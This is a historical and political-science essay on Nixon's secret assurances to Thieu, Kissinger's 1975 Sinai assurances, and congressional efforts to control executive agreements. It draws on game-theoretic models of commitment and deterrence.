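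The Senate's role in making treaties is fundamental, and the Constitution sets it out publicly. But presidents had made most international agreements without the Senate for decades, so a foreign government could not assume that Nixon was breaking the rules whenever he acted alone. The limit on his authority over aid was plain. Nixon had repeatedly told Thieu that Congress could cut off the money, and Thieu himself had planned an appeal to Congress in December 1972. On the use of force, American officials and senators were still arguing about how much a president could promise, so it would be hard to say that a violation was evident to Saigon.

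These two articles support Thieu's case that Nixon had the authority to commit the United States, but they do not show that Nixon meant to use it. Heads of state write many letters that are not treaties. The talk of "guarantees" and the exchange of promises for Thieu's signature suggest that Nixon intended a legal obligation, but the secrecy, the vagueness and the appeal to public support suggest that he did not. Leigh's conclusion that the letters were not legally binding is probably correct for the promise of aid. It is less certain for the promise to retaliate, and the letter of 17 January is the best evidence against it.

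No court was likely to decide the point. South Vietnam's independent government had ceased to exist on 30 April, and the communists who replaced it had no reason to sue the United States over a promise to bomb their own forces.

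## The Sinai assurances of 1975 and the laws on executive promises

In September 1975, while Ford was still refusing to show senators Nixon's letters to Thieu, Kissinger asked Congress to help carry out another settlement that depended on American promises. Israel had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula since the 1967 war. Under an agreement the two countries signed on 4 September, Israel would withdraw from the Mitla and Giddi passes and return the Abu Rudeis oilfields. To get it, Kissinger had given both governments written assurances, most of them to Israel. The agreement would take effect only after Congress approved the use of American civilians to monitor the passes, so members could demand to see the assurances before they voted.

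### What Kissinger promised Israel and Egypt

The published part of the American offer was modest. Up to 200 civilians would run three watch stations in the passes and check that two larger stations, one Egyptian and one Israeli, were used only for surveillance. Israel had first suggested that Americans run the larger stations too. According to *The U.S. Involvement in Sinai* (1985), Washington refused because this would have taken about 1,000 people.

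The other assurances were in four classified documents, three for Israel and one for Egypt. Under the most sensitive passage, if "a world power" (in practice the Soviet Union) threatened Israel, the United States would "consult promptly" with Israel about what support, "diplomatic or otherwise", it could lend "in accordance with its constitutional practices". If Egypt broke the agreement, the two governments would consult and discuss "possible remedial action" by the United States. Other passages dealt with keeping Israel supplied with oil even during an embargo on the United States, refusing to recognise the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), and jointly studying an Israeli request for Pershing missiles. Egypt's much shorter document offered similar consultation if Israel broke the agreement, and technical help with the Egyptian surveillance station.

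Nixon had promised Thieu a response "with full force", whereas Kissinger promised Israel only consultation about a response. Kissinger also wrote the constitutional limit into the promise, while Nixon had only warned Thieu, elsewhere in the letters, that Congress might cut off funds. Still, the phrase "or otherwise" in Kissinger's promise could cover military support, and several senators feared that it did.

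### How Congress got the texts

In his first session with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Kissinger promised to disclose all the American commitments, according to the press report *Welcome for pact*. The administration gave the documents to Congress in classified form, as the Case Act allowed. But parts of the texts leaked in the Israeli press, and *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* printed them on 16 and 17 September.

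The committee still wanted to publish them officially. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Sinai Accord Occupies Attention of Senate and House Committees* reported that the committee would not vote on the technicians until this dispute was over. Ford warned that delay could endanger the agreement. On 29 September he assured the Speaker of the House that the committees had "all U.S. commitments related to the Agreement".

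The committee then voted 12–2 to publish. Robert Griffin, a Michigan Republican, thought this illegal. Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, voted no because he considered most of the provisions "basically statements of intention" and feared that publication would make them more binding. Thieu had similarly wanted Nixon to speak publicly about his promises so that they would be more binding.

Some senators suspected that Kissinger had made further promises during the negotiations. The administration let John Sparkman and Clifford Case, the committee's chairman and senior Republican, review additional papers, but several colleagues objected to relying on two men's word. Paul Warnke, a former defence official, advised the committee not to obsess over finding every document. He said nobody could claim that Congress had acquiesced in "any commitment of which it has no knowledge". His argument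 was a sound answer to the worry about binding Congress, but it was less reassuring for a foreign government that had relied on an undisclosed promise.

### Binding, half-binding or neither

The senators and the State Department disagreed about the documents' legal status. Michael Glennon, the Senate's legislative counsel, concluded on 24 September that the main memorandum with Israel had no force in American law, because promises of that kind required a treaty. He compared its passage on a world power with similar clauses in America's mutual defence treaties. He judged one of the other documents a valid executive agreement and was unsure about the remaining two. He thought those two probably bound the United States internationally even if they were defective under American law, because Israel and Egypt could not reasonably have known about the defect.

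Leigh replied for the State Department that the president could make such agreements on his own authority and cited Supreme Court decisions upholding executive agreements. But he also said that some provisions were not legally binding, and at first did not specify which. Joseph Sisco, the under secretary of state, told the House committee that the provisions were too vague to make a binding contract. Kissinger agreed that "many provisions" were not binding commitments, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Senate Committee Moves Toward Resolution Approving Stationing of U.S. Personnel in Sinai*.

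Leigh had used the same distinction that summer to describe Nixon's letters. When it was applied to the Sinai assurances, George Ball, a former under secretary of state, pointed out that Israel and Egypt could not tell which level of commitment each provision carried. Senator Jacob Javits of New York, a strong supporter of Israel, answered that he cared only about what Congress understood. Ball replied, "I care very much how Jerusalem interprets this."

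Javits's position made tactical sense. Israel's supporters in the Senate played down the force of the promises because a precise account might lead Congress to reject them as too broad, or Israel to reject them as worthless. Less sympathetic senators wanted exact definitions, and some hoped that these would expose or kill the commitments. The Senate voted 59 to 32 to set aside a proposal to declassify the State Department's memorandum, which sorted the provisions by legal force.

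Joseph Biden, then a first-term Democratic senator from Delaware, wanted the Sinai resolution to describe the assurances as "only good faith statements of present intention". Leigh described the letters to Thieu in much the same way, but Biden wanted Israel and Egypt to hear this before they relied on the promises. Only two committee members supported him, and the full Senate also set his amendment aside. A motion to send the resolution back to committee failed 9–85, and even some senators who advocated a treaty voted against it.

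### What Congress approved and what it withheld

The House approved sending the technicians by 341–69 on 8 October, and the Senate followed by 70–18 the next day. Ford signed the resolution on 13 October. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-110* (1975) authorised only the published plan for the early-warning system. The technicians had to be volunteers and had to leave if Egypt and Israel started fighting or if both houses voted to withdraw them. Section 5 provided that the authority given "does not signify approval of the Congress of any other agreement, understanding, or commitment".

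Cannon (1975) recommended in *United States Participation in a Sinai Early-warning System* that Ford sign, and enclosed a budget office analysis that highlighted this disclaimer. The House committee had explained that the disclaimer covered any assurance, oral or written, that Israel, Egypt or any other country might think it could rely on. The committee also refused to let anyone describe the assurances as merely restating policy that Congress had already approved.

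Members of Congress had reason to be careful, because in 1970 and 1971 federal appeals courts had treated military appropriations and other laws as implied permission for the war in Vietnam. Glennon warned that without a disclaimer, a vote for 200 technicians could look like a vote for all four documents. Congress saw the promises in full and approved only the early-warning system. Israel and Egypt knew this when they went ahead, but Thieu had signed without knowing how Congress would react to Nixon's promises.

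### Whether members cited the letters to Thieu

Vietnam came up repeatedly that autumn. The House committee said it had taken almost a month partly to avoid repeating the haste of the 1964 Tonkin Gulf resolution. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina said that if Americans ever went again, "the President, the Congress and the people would all go together". Kissinger told House members that the technicians would not serve one side or the other, "in contrast to Vietnam", according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Kissinger Urges Massive Support for U.S. Participation in Sinai*.

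Nixon's letters are much harder to find in the record. *The U.S. Involvement in Sinai* quotes remarks on secrecy and on the legal force of the assurances, none of which mentions the letters. The floor debates alone fill about 165 pages of the Congressional Record, so a member may well have mentioned the letters in passing. But members built their case on the precedent of Tonkin Gulf, where Congress had voted too quickly for a public resolution.

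This is surprising, since Sparkman, Mansfield and Abourezk had all asked for the letters that spring and took part in the Sinai debate. The dispute over the letters may have made them more willing to insist on seeing Kissinger's promises. But the leaks and the need for a vote would also explain their insistence, and the quoted remarks do not show which mattered more.

### The assurances under later presidents

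The Sinai assurances lasted much longer than Nixon's. The watch stations opened in February 1976 with no more than about 175 Americans and operated until April 1982, under Ford, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. A multinational force then took over, with a new authorisation from Congress.

Carter extended the oil pledge in 1979. In 1981 the legal scholar Martin Feinrider argued that the original pledge had been illegal under American law but binding under international law, while the State Department considered it valid under both. Carter and Reagan also kept the promise on the PLO, and Congress wrote similar conditions into law in the 1980s. The United States opened formal talks with the organisation in December 1988, after its leader, Yasser Arafat, met the American conditions. Kissinger had promised only to study supplying Pershing missiles to Israel, which never received them.

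Ford also gave Israel a more private assurance in a letter to Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin on 1 September 1975. He wrote that the United States would give great weight to Israel's position that it must remain on the Golan Heights in any peace with Syria. The letter was not among the texts published that autumn, yet Secretary of State James Baker reaffirmed it in 1991. So one president's private assurance could still hold under another when it required only diplomatic support.

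The Sinai assurances that most resembled Nixon's promises were never seriously tested. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so no later president had to decide what "remedial action" to take against an Egyptian invasion. Israel also had strong support in Congress, which voted it large amounts of aid each year. The treaty and this support explain the record better than the legal form of the assurances, most of which Congress had refused to endorse.

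### Three proposals to control executive agreements

While Congress argued about particular promises, several senators wanted a general rule. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina had introduced a bill in 1972 to let Congress veto executive agreements. Erickson (1972), in *Executive Agreements and S. 3475*, opposed the bill on behalf of the Justice Department. A later version passed the Senate without debate in November 1974, but the House did not take it up, and three more proposals followed.

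| Proposal | Sponsor and date | What it covered | What Congress could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 632 | Lloyd Bentsen, February 1975 | Binding agreements, except those based on the Constitution, a treaty or a law | Both houses could block an agreement within 60 days | Not enacted |
| S. 1251 | John Glenn, March 1975 | Formal or informal understandings that committed American resources or were meant to give that impression | The Senate alone could block an agreement within 60 days | Not enacted |
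| S. Res. 486 | Dick Clark, July 1976 | Significant political, military or economic commitments | The Senate could declare an agreement a treaty and refuse to consider funding it | Not adopted |

Under both 1975 bills, the president could send sensitive texts to Congress in secret. But the committees that received them would have to notify other members, who could then read the texts. Agreements would normally take effect only after 60 days of continuous session, although under Glenn's bill the Senate could approve one sooner.

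Supporters argued that presidents had used executive agreements to escape the treaty requirement. When Glenn and Case discussed the problem on the Senate floor, the record included Johnson's article *Foreign Policy by Executive Fiat*, which traced the growth of presidential power to the Second World War and the cold war. Critics also doubted that the Case Act was working. In August 1975 *The New York Times* reported Representative Les Aspin's estimate that the executive branch had withheld at least 400 agreements from Congress since the act passed. The newspaper also reported that the administration did not consider them executive agreements. Officials objected that a 60-day wait would unsettle foreign governments and might undo delicate compromises.

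Glenn's definition closely fits Nixon's letters, which promised aid and "full force" and were meant to give Thieu the impression that the United States was committing money and forces. If Glenn's bill had been law in January 1973, Nixon could not have argued that he was only stating his intentions. He would also have struggled to meet his own timetable, since he wrote on 5 January and wanted Thieu's signature before the end of the month.

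### Scalia's objections

Antonin Scalia, the assistant attorney general who later became a Supreme Court justice, testified before Abourezk's subcommittee on 15 May 1975. Scalia (1975), in *Executive Agreements (S. 1251 and S. 632)*, began with the drafting of Bentsen's bill. He said that every lawful executive agreement rested on the Constitution, a treaty or a statute, and that the bill exempted all such agreements, so it would apply only to unlawful ones. An earlier version had exempted only agreements based on "specific" authority, but the Judiciary Committee had deleted that word to protect the president's implied powers.

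He thought Glenn's bill went too far the other way. Read literally, it could cover an oral arrangement between immigration officers and Mexican authorities on when to hand over a group of migrants. Yet it might miss important promises, because officials could say that an informal understanding did not even give the impression of a binding commitment. Congress would still depend on the executive's good faith. This criticism also applies to Nixon's letters, though an official would have found it hard to argue that his "guarantees" gave no such impression.

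Scalia's constitutional argument had two parts. The first was that some powers, such as recognising governments, belonged to the president alone, and Congress could not restrict them even by an ordinary law. He borrowed an example from the subcommittee's report: if a president agreed to pardon a foreigner in return for similar treatment of an American abroad, Congress could not cancel the pardon.

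The second part concerned powers that Congress could restrict. Scalia argued that Congress had to do so by passing a law and presenting it to the president, who could veto it. A concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president, avoided the veto. He noted that at the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Madison had warned that Congress might evade the veto by calling its acts resolutions. The framers then added a clause requiring Congress to present resolutions as well as bills to the president. Scalia thought Glenn's proposal to let the Senate act alone was worse because it cut out the House too.

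Scalia rejected the argument, which supporters could make, that if Congress may take a power away entirely, it may also leave the power in place and supervise its use. He compared this to selling land. An owner may refuse to sell, but cannot sell and then keep restrictions that are inconsistent with the buyer's full ownership. Scalia also had to explain why presidents had signed laws containing such vetoes since the 1930s. He noted that Franklin Roosevelt had signed one in 1941 while privately recording that he thought the provision unconstitutional.

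The Supreme Court largely adopted Scalia's view of legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Ford had accepted another such veto when he signed the Sinai resolution, five months after Scalia testified. The clause let both houses order the technicians home without his consent. His budget office told him that the Justice Department usually opposed such clauses, but he evidently wanted the agreement more than a constitutional argument.

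Scalia conceded that when an agreement dealt with something Congress controlled, a president relying on the Constitution alone had to make it conditional on legislation, "expressly or impliedly". By that standard, Nixon could promise Thieu aid only on condition that Congress voted for it. His repeated warnings about a cutoff might have implied this condition, but the sentence promising aid in the letter of 5 January did not state it.

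Scalia had also prepared a passage arguing that legislative vetoes would eventually harm Congress, because members would give presidents broad powers and avoid hard decisions, trusting that they could object later. He cut it before testifying and explained in a note to Buchen that he and the budget office had found it "true but impolitic".

The administration also lobbied members of Congress privately. Janka (1976) recalled in *Impending Congressional Action on Executive Agreements* that Ford had met Case and Representative Clement Zablocki in June 1975 and persuaded them to delay legislation.

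### The Treaty Powers Resolution

Clark, an Iowa Democrat, tried to avoid the veto problem by changing the Senate's own procedures. Under his resolution, any agreement involving a significant political, military or economic commitment counted as a treaty. If a president did not submit such an agreement, the Senate could vote that he should have. Any senator could then raise a point of order against a bill funding it, and the Senate could not consider the funding until it had consented to the treaty.

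At hearings that July, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty Powers Resolution* (1977), Clark listed recent treaties the Senate had consented to, including agreements on shrimp fishing off Brazil and on three uninhabited coral reefs in the Caribbean. Presidents had meanwhile used executive agreements for military bases in Spain and Bahrain and for the first limits on strategic nuclear weapons. Clark expected a Democrat to win the White House that autumn and warned his colleagues not to relax, saying their principles would be tested when they liked the president's proposals.

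The administration called the resolution an unconstitutional "distortion of the legislative process" because it would obstruct money for agreements that were already valid and binding. Clark answered that the Constitution let each house set its own rules and gave Congress control of spending. His position was stronger than Bentsen's or Glenn's had been, since the Senate would be declining to vote money, which it can always do, rather than cancelling an agreement. But because the resolution worked only by withholding money, it would not have helped against a promise the Senate did not know about, or one a president could carry out with money he already had.

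The Senate did not adopt it. In 1978 it passed a milder resolution asking presidents to consult about whether an agreement should be a treaty.

### The Case Act after 2022

Congress had more success in strengthening the duty to report. In 1977 it required other agencies to send their agreements to the State Department within 20 days, and in 1978 it extended the Case Act to oral agreements, which officials had to put in writing. But an administration could still avoid reporting a promise by deciding that it was not legally binding, a problem that Leigh's argument had exposed.

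Congress addressed this in section 5947 of the defence authorisation act for 2023. President Biden signed the act on 23 December 2022, and the section took effect on 19 September 2023. Every month, the secretary of state must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of new international agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments", with an explanation of the legal authority for each. The State Department must also publish the texts, with exceptions that include classified material.

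A non-binding instrument qualifies if it involves a foreign government, international organisation or other foreign entity, and if either it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy or the chair or senior minority member of one of the committees has written to the secretary about it. The department must include in the text it provides any side letter made "contemporaneously and in conjunction with" the main document, and the law requires a liberal interpretation of that phrase.

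The largest exclusion in the 2022 amendment covers non-binding instruments made under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely on. The executive branch must still report binding military and intelligence agreements to Congress. In 1975 it had sought more freedom. In a memorandum filed with Scalia's testimony, Gordon Baldwin of the State Department argued that the president could sometimes withhold even binding intelligence agreements from Congress, despite the Case Act. Leigh sent the memorandum to Buchen as Baldwin's "best effort to make such a case".

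Compliance up to 2026 is hard to measure from the published texts, because they leave out documents the State Department has judged insignificant, classified or exempt. Committee members can override a judgment about significance by writing to the secretary, but only if they know the document exists.

### The letter of 5 January 1973 under both versions

Under the original Case Act, the secretary of state had to report Nixon's promise of aid and "full force" only if it formed part of an international agreement. Nixon made the promise in exchange for Thieu's signature, which is one argument for reporting it. The act's purpose is another. According to Baldwin's memorandum, Congress mainly wanted to see significant national commitments that might cause "tensions and irritations" with the executive, and a promise to resume a war was plainly one.

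The letter's wording, however, suggests that it was not a binding agreement. The State Department's formal criteria, published in 1981, included whether the parties intended to be legally bound and whether the terms were specific enough to enforce. "Full force" is not specific, and the letter did not take the usual form of an agreement. Nixon's lawyers could therefore have defended not sending the letter to Congress, but only by maintaining that Thieu had no legal right to what Nixon had promised him. Whether the original act covered the letter is uncertain, and the administration itself would have made that decision.

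Under the amended act, that defence would no longer be enough. The secretary would have to report the letter as an agreement if it was binding, and even if it was not, it would have a significant impact on foreign policy by any reasonable standard. It also looks very much like a side letter to the Paris Accords, written three weeks before the signing to secure one party's consent. Congressional leaders and the committees would have received it in February 1973, in classified form if necessary, about three months before the House first voted against the bombing of Cambodia.

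On balance, the amended act would have required Nixon's administration to report the letter. The administration could still have argued that a letter stating Nixon's own plans was not an instrument made with a foreign government, but this argument is weak because Nixon asked for Thieu's signature in return. It could also have argued that retaliation rested on the president's authority over the armed forces and so fell within the military exclusion. That is more plausible for the threat of force, but it does not cover the promise of economic aid in the same letter, and Congress seems to have written the exclusion for arrangements the military makes itself.

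The amended act would also have helped Sparkman in April 1975. As chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, he could have made the letters subject to the reporting duty by writing to Kissinger, unless the military exclusion applied. Ford could not have withheld them simply by calling them statements of intention.

But in early 1973 the duty to report would have fallen on the secretary of state, William Rogers. Kissinger had largely bypassed Rogers, who may not have known about the letters.

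## Why the promise did not bind Congress or the next president

If Rogers had reported the letters in early 1973, the committees would have known what Nixon had promised, but Congress could still have refused to pay for it. Nixon had made the promise on behalf of the United States, which would have to keep it. By the time Thieu asked for the bombers in March 1975, Nixon had left office, and the decision was up to Ford and Congress.

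### Five promises compared

American leaders made several related promises between 1972 and 1975, including one by Nixon to Congress itself.

| Promise | Who had authority to keep it | Who knew its terms | Who controlled the money | Who held office when it fell due | What the other side could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's letters to Thieu, to January 1973 | Nixon for bombing, until the ban; Congress for aid | Nixon, Kissinger and a few aides; Thieu and his advisers | Congress | Nixon in 1973, Ford in 1975 | Thieu's signature, until 27 January |
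| Nixon's talks with Thieu at San Clemente, April 1973 | Congress for aid | The public saw a communiqué but not the private talks | Congress | Nixon, then Ford | A second signature, in June |
| Nixon's pledge to the House, June 1973 | The president | Everyone | Congress | Nixon, then Ford | Money for further combat |
| Ford's message to Thieu, August 1974 | Congress for both bombing and aid | The public heard only a general version | Congress | Ford | Almost nothing |
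| Kissinger's Sinai assurances, September 1975 | The president for consultation; Congress for the technicians | Congress and, through leaks, the public | Congress | Ford, Carter and Reagan | Israel's withdrawal until Congress voted; later, its cooperation in peace talks |

Congress controlled the money in every case, but some of these promises lasted longer than others, partly because they required less. In Vietnam, Nixon and Ford both kept the June 1973 pledge to ask Congress before taking further military action. They only had to refrain from bombing, which the law soon required anyway, and Congress could refuse to fund any bombing. The Sinai assurances mostly required consultation, and Israel had strong support in Congress. Thieu needed American presidents to spend money and perhaps to fight, and after he signed the Paris Accords he had little that they still wanted.

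The timing of the exchange also worked against Thieu. In the letter of 20 January that Kissinger cabled to Bunker, Nixon demanded Thieu's assurance, "on the most personal basis", that he would sign. Nixon would know within a week whether Thieu had done so, while Thieu might wait years to learn whether Nixon would keep his promise.

Thieu described what he had given up in a letter to Nixon of 11 June 1973, relayed in *Backchannel Message From the Acting Ambassador to Vietnam (Whitehouse)* (Whitehouse, 1973). He wrote that he had signed to show his cooperation, free the American prisoners and let American troops leave. The prisoners and troops were home by the beginning of April, so he could no longer delay the return of either. In exchange, he had relied on Nixon's "formal assurances" that there would be "extremely violent reactions" if the North broke the agreement. That wording is closer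 to what Haig told him in person in January, that Nixon would "react violently", than to the wording of Nixon's letters. Thieu evidently counted the conversations as part of the promise.

Nixon now wanted Saigon to sign a second document, the June communiqué, which gave Thieu some leverage again for a few weeks. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that the United States had gone to "extraordinary lengths" to meet Saigon's concerns and had consulted it for five weeks. Saigon won clauses on elections and the demilitarised zone, and the negotiators weakened the passages on marking out which side controlled which territory.

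These changes did not strengthen enforcement. Thieu complained that the American responses to infiltration had been "rather mild" and that the communiqué would end even those, but he gave in to Nixon's threat over aid.

Nixon had also argued that signing the communiqué would give him time to head off congressional action over Cambodia. Thieu replied that an appearance of progress would do the opposite, "inciting the Congress to formalize the termination of all U.S. involvement". He wanted more publicity for the North's violations, so that Congress would not restrict what Nixon could do. Sixteen days after the signing, Congress added North and South Vietnam to the funding ban. Thieu had predicted this, although the communiqué may have done little to cause it.

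After June 1973, Thieu's main remaining leverage was that his defeat would embarrass the United States. This mattered most to Nixon and Kissinger that year, when a collapse would have come soon after their peace agreement. It mattered less as time passed, especially if they wanted only a decent interval between the American withdrawal and South Vietnam's defeat.

### Public threats and private ones

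Political scientists have studied whether leaders are more likely to keep promises and threats made in public. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues. Democratic leaders face stronger audiences and so are less likely to back down, which makes their threats more informative. Fearon assumed that people at home can see the confrontation and will punish a retreat.

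By this reasoning, Nixon's letters carried no audience cost because the American public had not seen them. This fits Thieu's repeated requests for public statements. But Nixon also threatened Hanoi in public, and those threats should have been harder to abandon. On 29 March 1973, two weeks after his press-conference warning, he said on television that North Vietnam's leaders "should have no doubt as to the consequences" if they broke the agreement, according to Papers Past's *Nixon Warns Hanoi*. He then put off the strikes, and there was no public outcry. Audience costs work only if people dislike a broken threat more than the war that carrying it out would bring. Most Americans opposed renewed bombing, so Nixon probably expected carrying out the threat to hurt him more politically than dropping it.

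The political scientist Reiter (2025) argues that states prefer flexible policies, rejecting the conventional view that they must limit their own options to protect their interests. Nixon's letters fit this argument well, since their wording allowed him to stay out of a war he no longer wanted. But that flexibility also made the promise less useful to Thieu.

Secrecy can help the side making a threat. In Kurizaki's model in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), both leaders have domestic audiences. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can work just as well because the other leader can give in without being humiliated at home. Kurizaki's example is the Alaska boundary dispute between the United States and Britain, which acted for Canada.

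Kurizaki's model of private threats explains Nixon's ultimatum to Thieu better than his promise. A public ultimatum in January 1973 would have made it harder for Thieu to yield without looking like an American puppet. The model fits the promise of retaliation less well because Nixon made it to an ally, and Hanoi could not respond to letters it had not received. Nixon also warned Hanoi privately, which is closer to the model, but the infiltration continued.

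A secret can also give its recipient a hold over the person who shares it. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) uses this to explain how leaders can reassure an enemy in private. If a leader faces strong opposition at home, the enemy can punish him by revealing what he said, and his willingness to take that risk makes the reassurance more believable. One of the article's two cases is Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972.

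Thieu was an ally, but he had a similar hold over Nixon, who faced strong opposition in Congress. If the theory extends to allies, Thieu might have threatened to publish Nixon's letters when Nixon did not respond to the first violations of the Paris agreement. Thieu's known letters do not suggest that he did. Publication would also have hurt Thieu, who needed aid from Congress, because it would have confirmed Congress's suspicion that Nixon planned another air war. Members would probably have been angry with Nixon for making the promise and would not have pressed him to keep it. When Thieu finally described the promise on television in April 1975, he had little left to lose, but Nixon had already resigned.

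### Punishing a leader or a country

McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, ask whether a wronged country should punish the leader who cheated it or the whole nation. They use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in any one round by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Each side receives R if both cooperate and a lower payoff, P, if both cheat. A side that cheats a cooperating partner receives T, the highest payoff. The discount factor, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a side values the next round compared with the present one.

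Suppose that the partner punishes the whole nation by never cooperating with it again. Honesty then brings R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 4, R is 3 and P is 2, δ must be at least 1/2.

If the partner instead punishes only the leader, cooperation can resume once he leaves office. Citizens will remove him if the cost of doing so is no more than (R − P)δ/(1 − δ). Let V be the value to the leader of each round in office. He will cooperate when:

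δ ≥ (T − R)/(T + V − R)

If V is 10, δ only needs to be 1/11. The model therefore predicts that leaders will be more trustworthy if citizens can easily remove them, provided this is true in both countries.

Nixon and Thieu did not fit these assumptions very well. Thieu was much harder to remove than an American president, and Nixon could not run for a third term. The model also has one leader deciding policy, but Nixon never controlled aid, and after August 1973 he could not lawfully order the bombing.

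Cooperation also requires that both sides still have something to exchange. Once Thieu had signed, the United States lost little if he stopped cooperating, so P was close to R. If P rises from 2 to 2.9 in the example, δ must be at least 0.91. If P equals R, δ must be 1, and citizens would give up nothing to remove a leader who had cheated Thieu. Thieu had almost no way to punish either Nixon or the United States, so it made little difference which he targeted.

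The model is more useful for understanding the change of president. If a partner blames only the leader for a broken promise, the next leader starts with a clean record. Thieu wrote hopefully to Ford in 1974. But if the promise was Nixon's alone, Ford had no duty to keep it, though he chose to renew it in general terms. Jespersen (2002), in *Kissinger, Ford, and Congress*, argues that Ford could have used his position as a new president, "not tied to past failures", to change course. Jespersen finds the continuity unsurprising, since Kissinger had kept both his posts and Ford was cautious by nature.

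By April 1975, some people apparently wanted Ford to let the blame shift to Saigon, Nixon and even Kissinger, according to *Secret agreement alleged* (Press, 1975). Replacing Nixon with Ford could help the United States escape blame, but it did not restore Thieu's aid, because Congress still controlled the money.

Other governments could have punished the United States by refusing to trust its promises, but Israel and Egypt accepted new American assurances four months after Saigon fell. Unlike Nixon's private guarantees, however, Congress could read these assurances before voting on whether to send American technicians to the Sinai.

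### Visible and hidden instructions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a negotiator can strengthen a commitment by acting through an agent. If the other side can see that the agent cannot change his instructions, it has good reason to expect him to follow them. An agent may also have his own reasons to carry out a threat. An insurance company, for example, may be more willing than a private person to fight a claim in court because it has to protect its reputation in later cases.

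In *Game Playing Agents* (1991), the economist Michael Katz studied cases where a rival cannot see the instructions a principal gives an agent. In the simplest case, hidden instructions give the principal no power to commit, because the rival cannot respond to terms it cannot see. They can still matter when the principal and agent have conflicting interests that their contract must manage. Visible instructions may be no better if the principal and agent can secretly renegotiate, since the rival will expect them to do so when it suits them.

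Nixon made his promise in private letters to Thieu. Hanoi could not read them, so they could not add to American credibility there. The secrecy also meant that Nixon could abandon the promise without Congress or the public noticing.

The funding ban was much closer to the commitment Schelling described. It was public, it applied to whoever was president, and changing it required a new law. It committed the United States to staying out of the war. Unlike Schelling's negotiators, Congress was not trying to improve its bargaining position, but Hanoi could still rely on the restriction.

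### How the ban changed Hanoi's calculation

A small model shows why the difference mattered. To retaliate, the United States needed a willing president, legal authority and money. Let *w* be the probability that the president is willing, *a* the probability that the law allows him to act if he is, and *f* the probability that he then has the funds. The probability of retaliation, *p*, is:

p = w × a × f

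The values below are illustrations, not estimates from historical data.

| Situation | Willing president (*w*) | Legal authority (*a*) | Funds (*f*) | Retaliation (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1973: Nixon appears resolute | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.486 |
| April 1973: Nixon has let violations pass | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
| After the ban: equally hesitant president | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
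| After the ban: president certain to want to bomb | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

After the ban, *a* is mainly the chance that Congress would lift it in time. The value of *f* stays high because a Congress willing to lift the ban would probably also provide the money.

Suppose that North Vietnam gains *G* by attacking if the United States does not retaliate, and loses *L* if it does. If the North keeps the ceasefire, it gains nothing. The expected gain from attacking is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when:

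p < G/(G + L)

If North Vietnam would lose three times as much from bombing as it would gain from an unpunished attack, deterring it takes at least a 25 per cent chance of bombing. On these numbers, the North would hold back in January 1973 but have a very slight incentive to attack in April. After the ban, it would gain by attacking even if the president were certain to want to bomb. To deter it, the president would need at least a 28 per cent chance of persuading Congress to lift the ban.

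In the model, the disputed question of whether Congress destroyed a working deterrent depends on *w*, how willing Hanoi thought Nixon was to carry out his threat. Before the ban, *a* times *f* was 0.81, so deterrence required *w* to be at least 0.31. Congress removed an effective threat if *w* was that high in June 1973; otherwise the threat had already failed. Accounts of how much Hanoi feared American bombing that year conflict, so they do not settle which was true.

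Whether the threat of bombing could deter Hanoi also depends on how much Hanoi wanted to win. Jespersen argues that unification would always matter more to the Vietnamese than keeping the country divided would matter to the United States. If Hanoi would gain as much from an unpunished attack as it would lose from bombing, the probability of bombing needed to deter an attack rises to 0.5, and even the January value of 0.486 is too low.

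The model can also explain why North Vietnam waited while it rebuilt its army. *G* was small in 1973 because an attack was unlikely to succeed even without American bombing. It grew as the North recovered and the South weakened. Jespersen cites an estimate that more than 200,000 South Vietnamese soldiers deserted in 1974. But Soviet and Chinese aid to Hanoi fell after 1973, so the balance did not shift entirely in the North's favour.

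The three probabilities also affected one another. Nixon was less willing to bomb partly because he expected Congress to object, so *w* could fall before Congress passed any law. A president might also defy the ban. In May 1975 Ford ordered air strikes on Cambodia without first obtaining authority from Congress, while trying to recover the *Mayaguez*, a seized American merchant ship, and its crew. Many members of Congress praised him. A brief rescue of Americans was much easier to defend than a new air campaign for Saigon, but the strikes show that the ban did not reduce the chance of American bombing to zero.

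### What a private letter could change

Suppose that Thieu and Hanoi both start by putting Nixon's willingness at 0.3, which makes the probability of retaliation 0.243. Thieu then receives the promise. How much it should change his mind depends on whether a president who did not mean it would have written the same thing. If a sincere president would certainly write the letter, and an insincere one would do so with probability *b*, Bayes' rule gives Thieu a new estimate of Nixon's willingness:

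w = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7b)

If *b* is 2/7, Thieu's estimate doubles to 0.6, and he puts the probability of retaliation at 0.486. If *b* is 1, he learns nothing new from the letter, and his estimate stays at 0.3. Nixon wanted Thieu's signature whether or not he would later bomb, so *b* was probably high. Thieu wanted evidence of retaliation that January, which suggests he recognised the problem.

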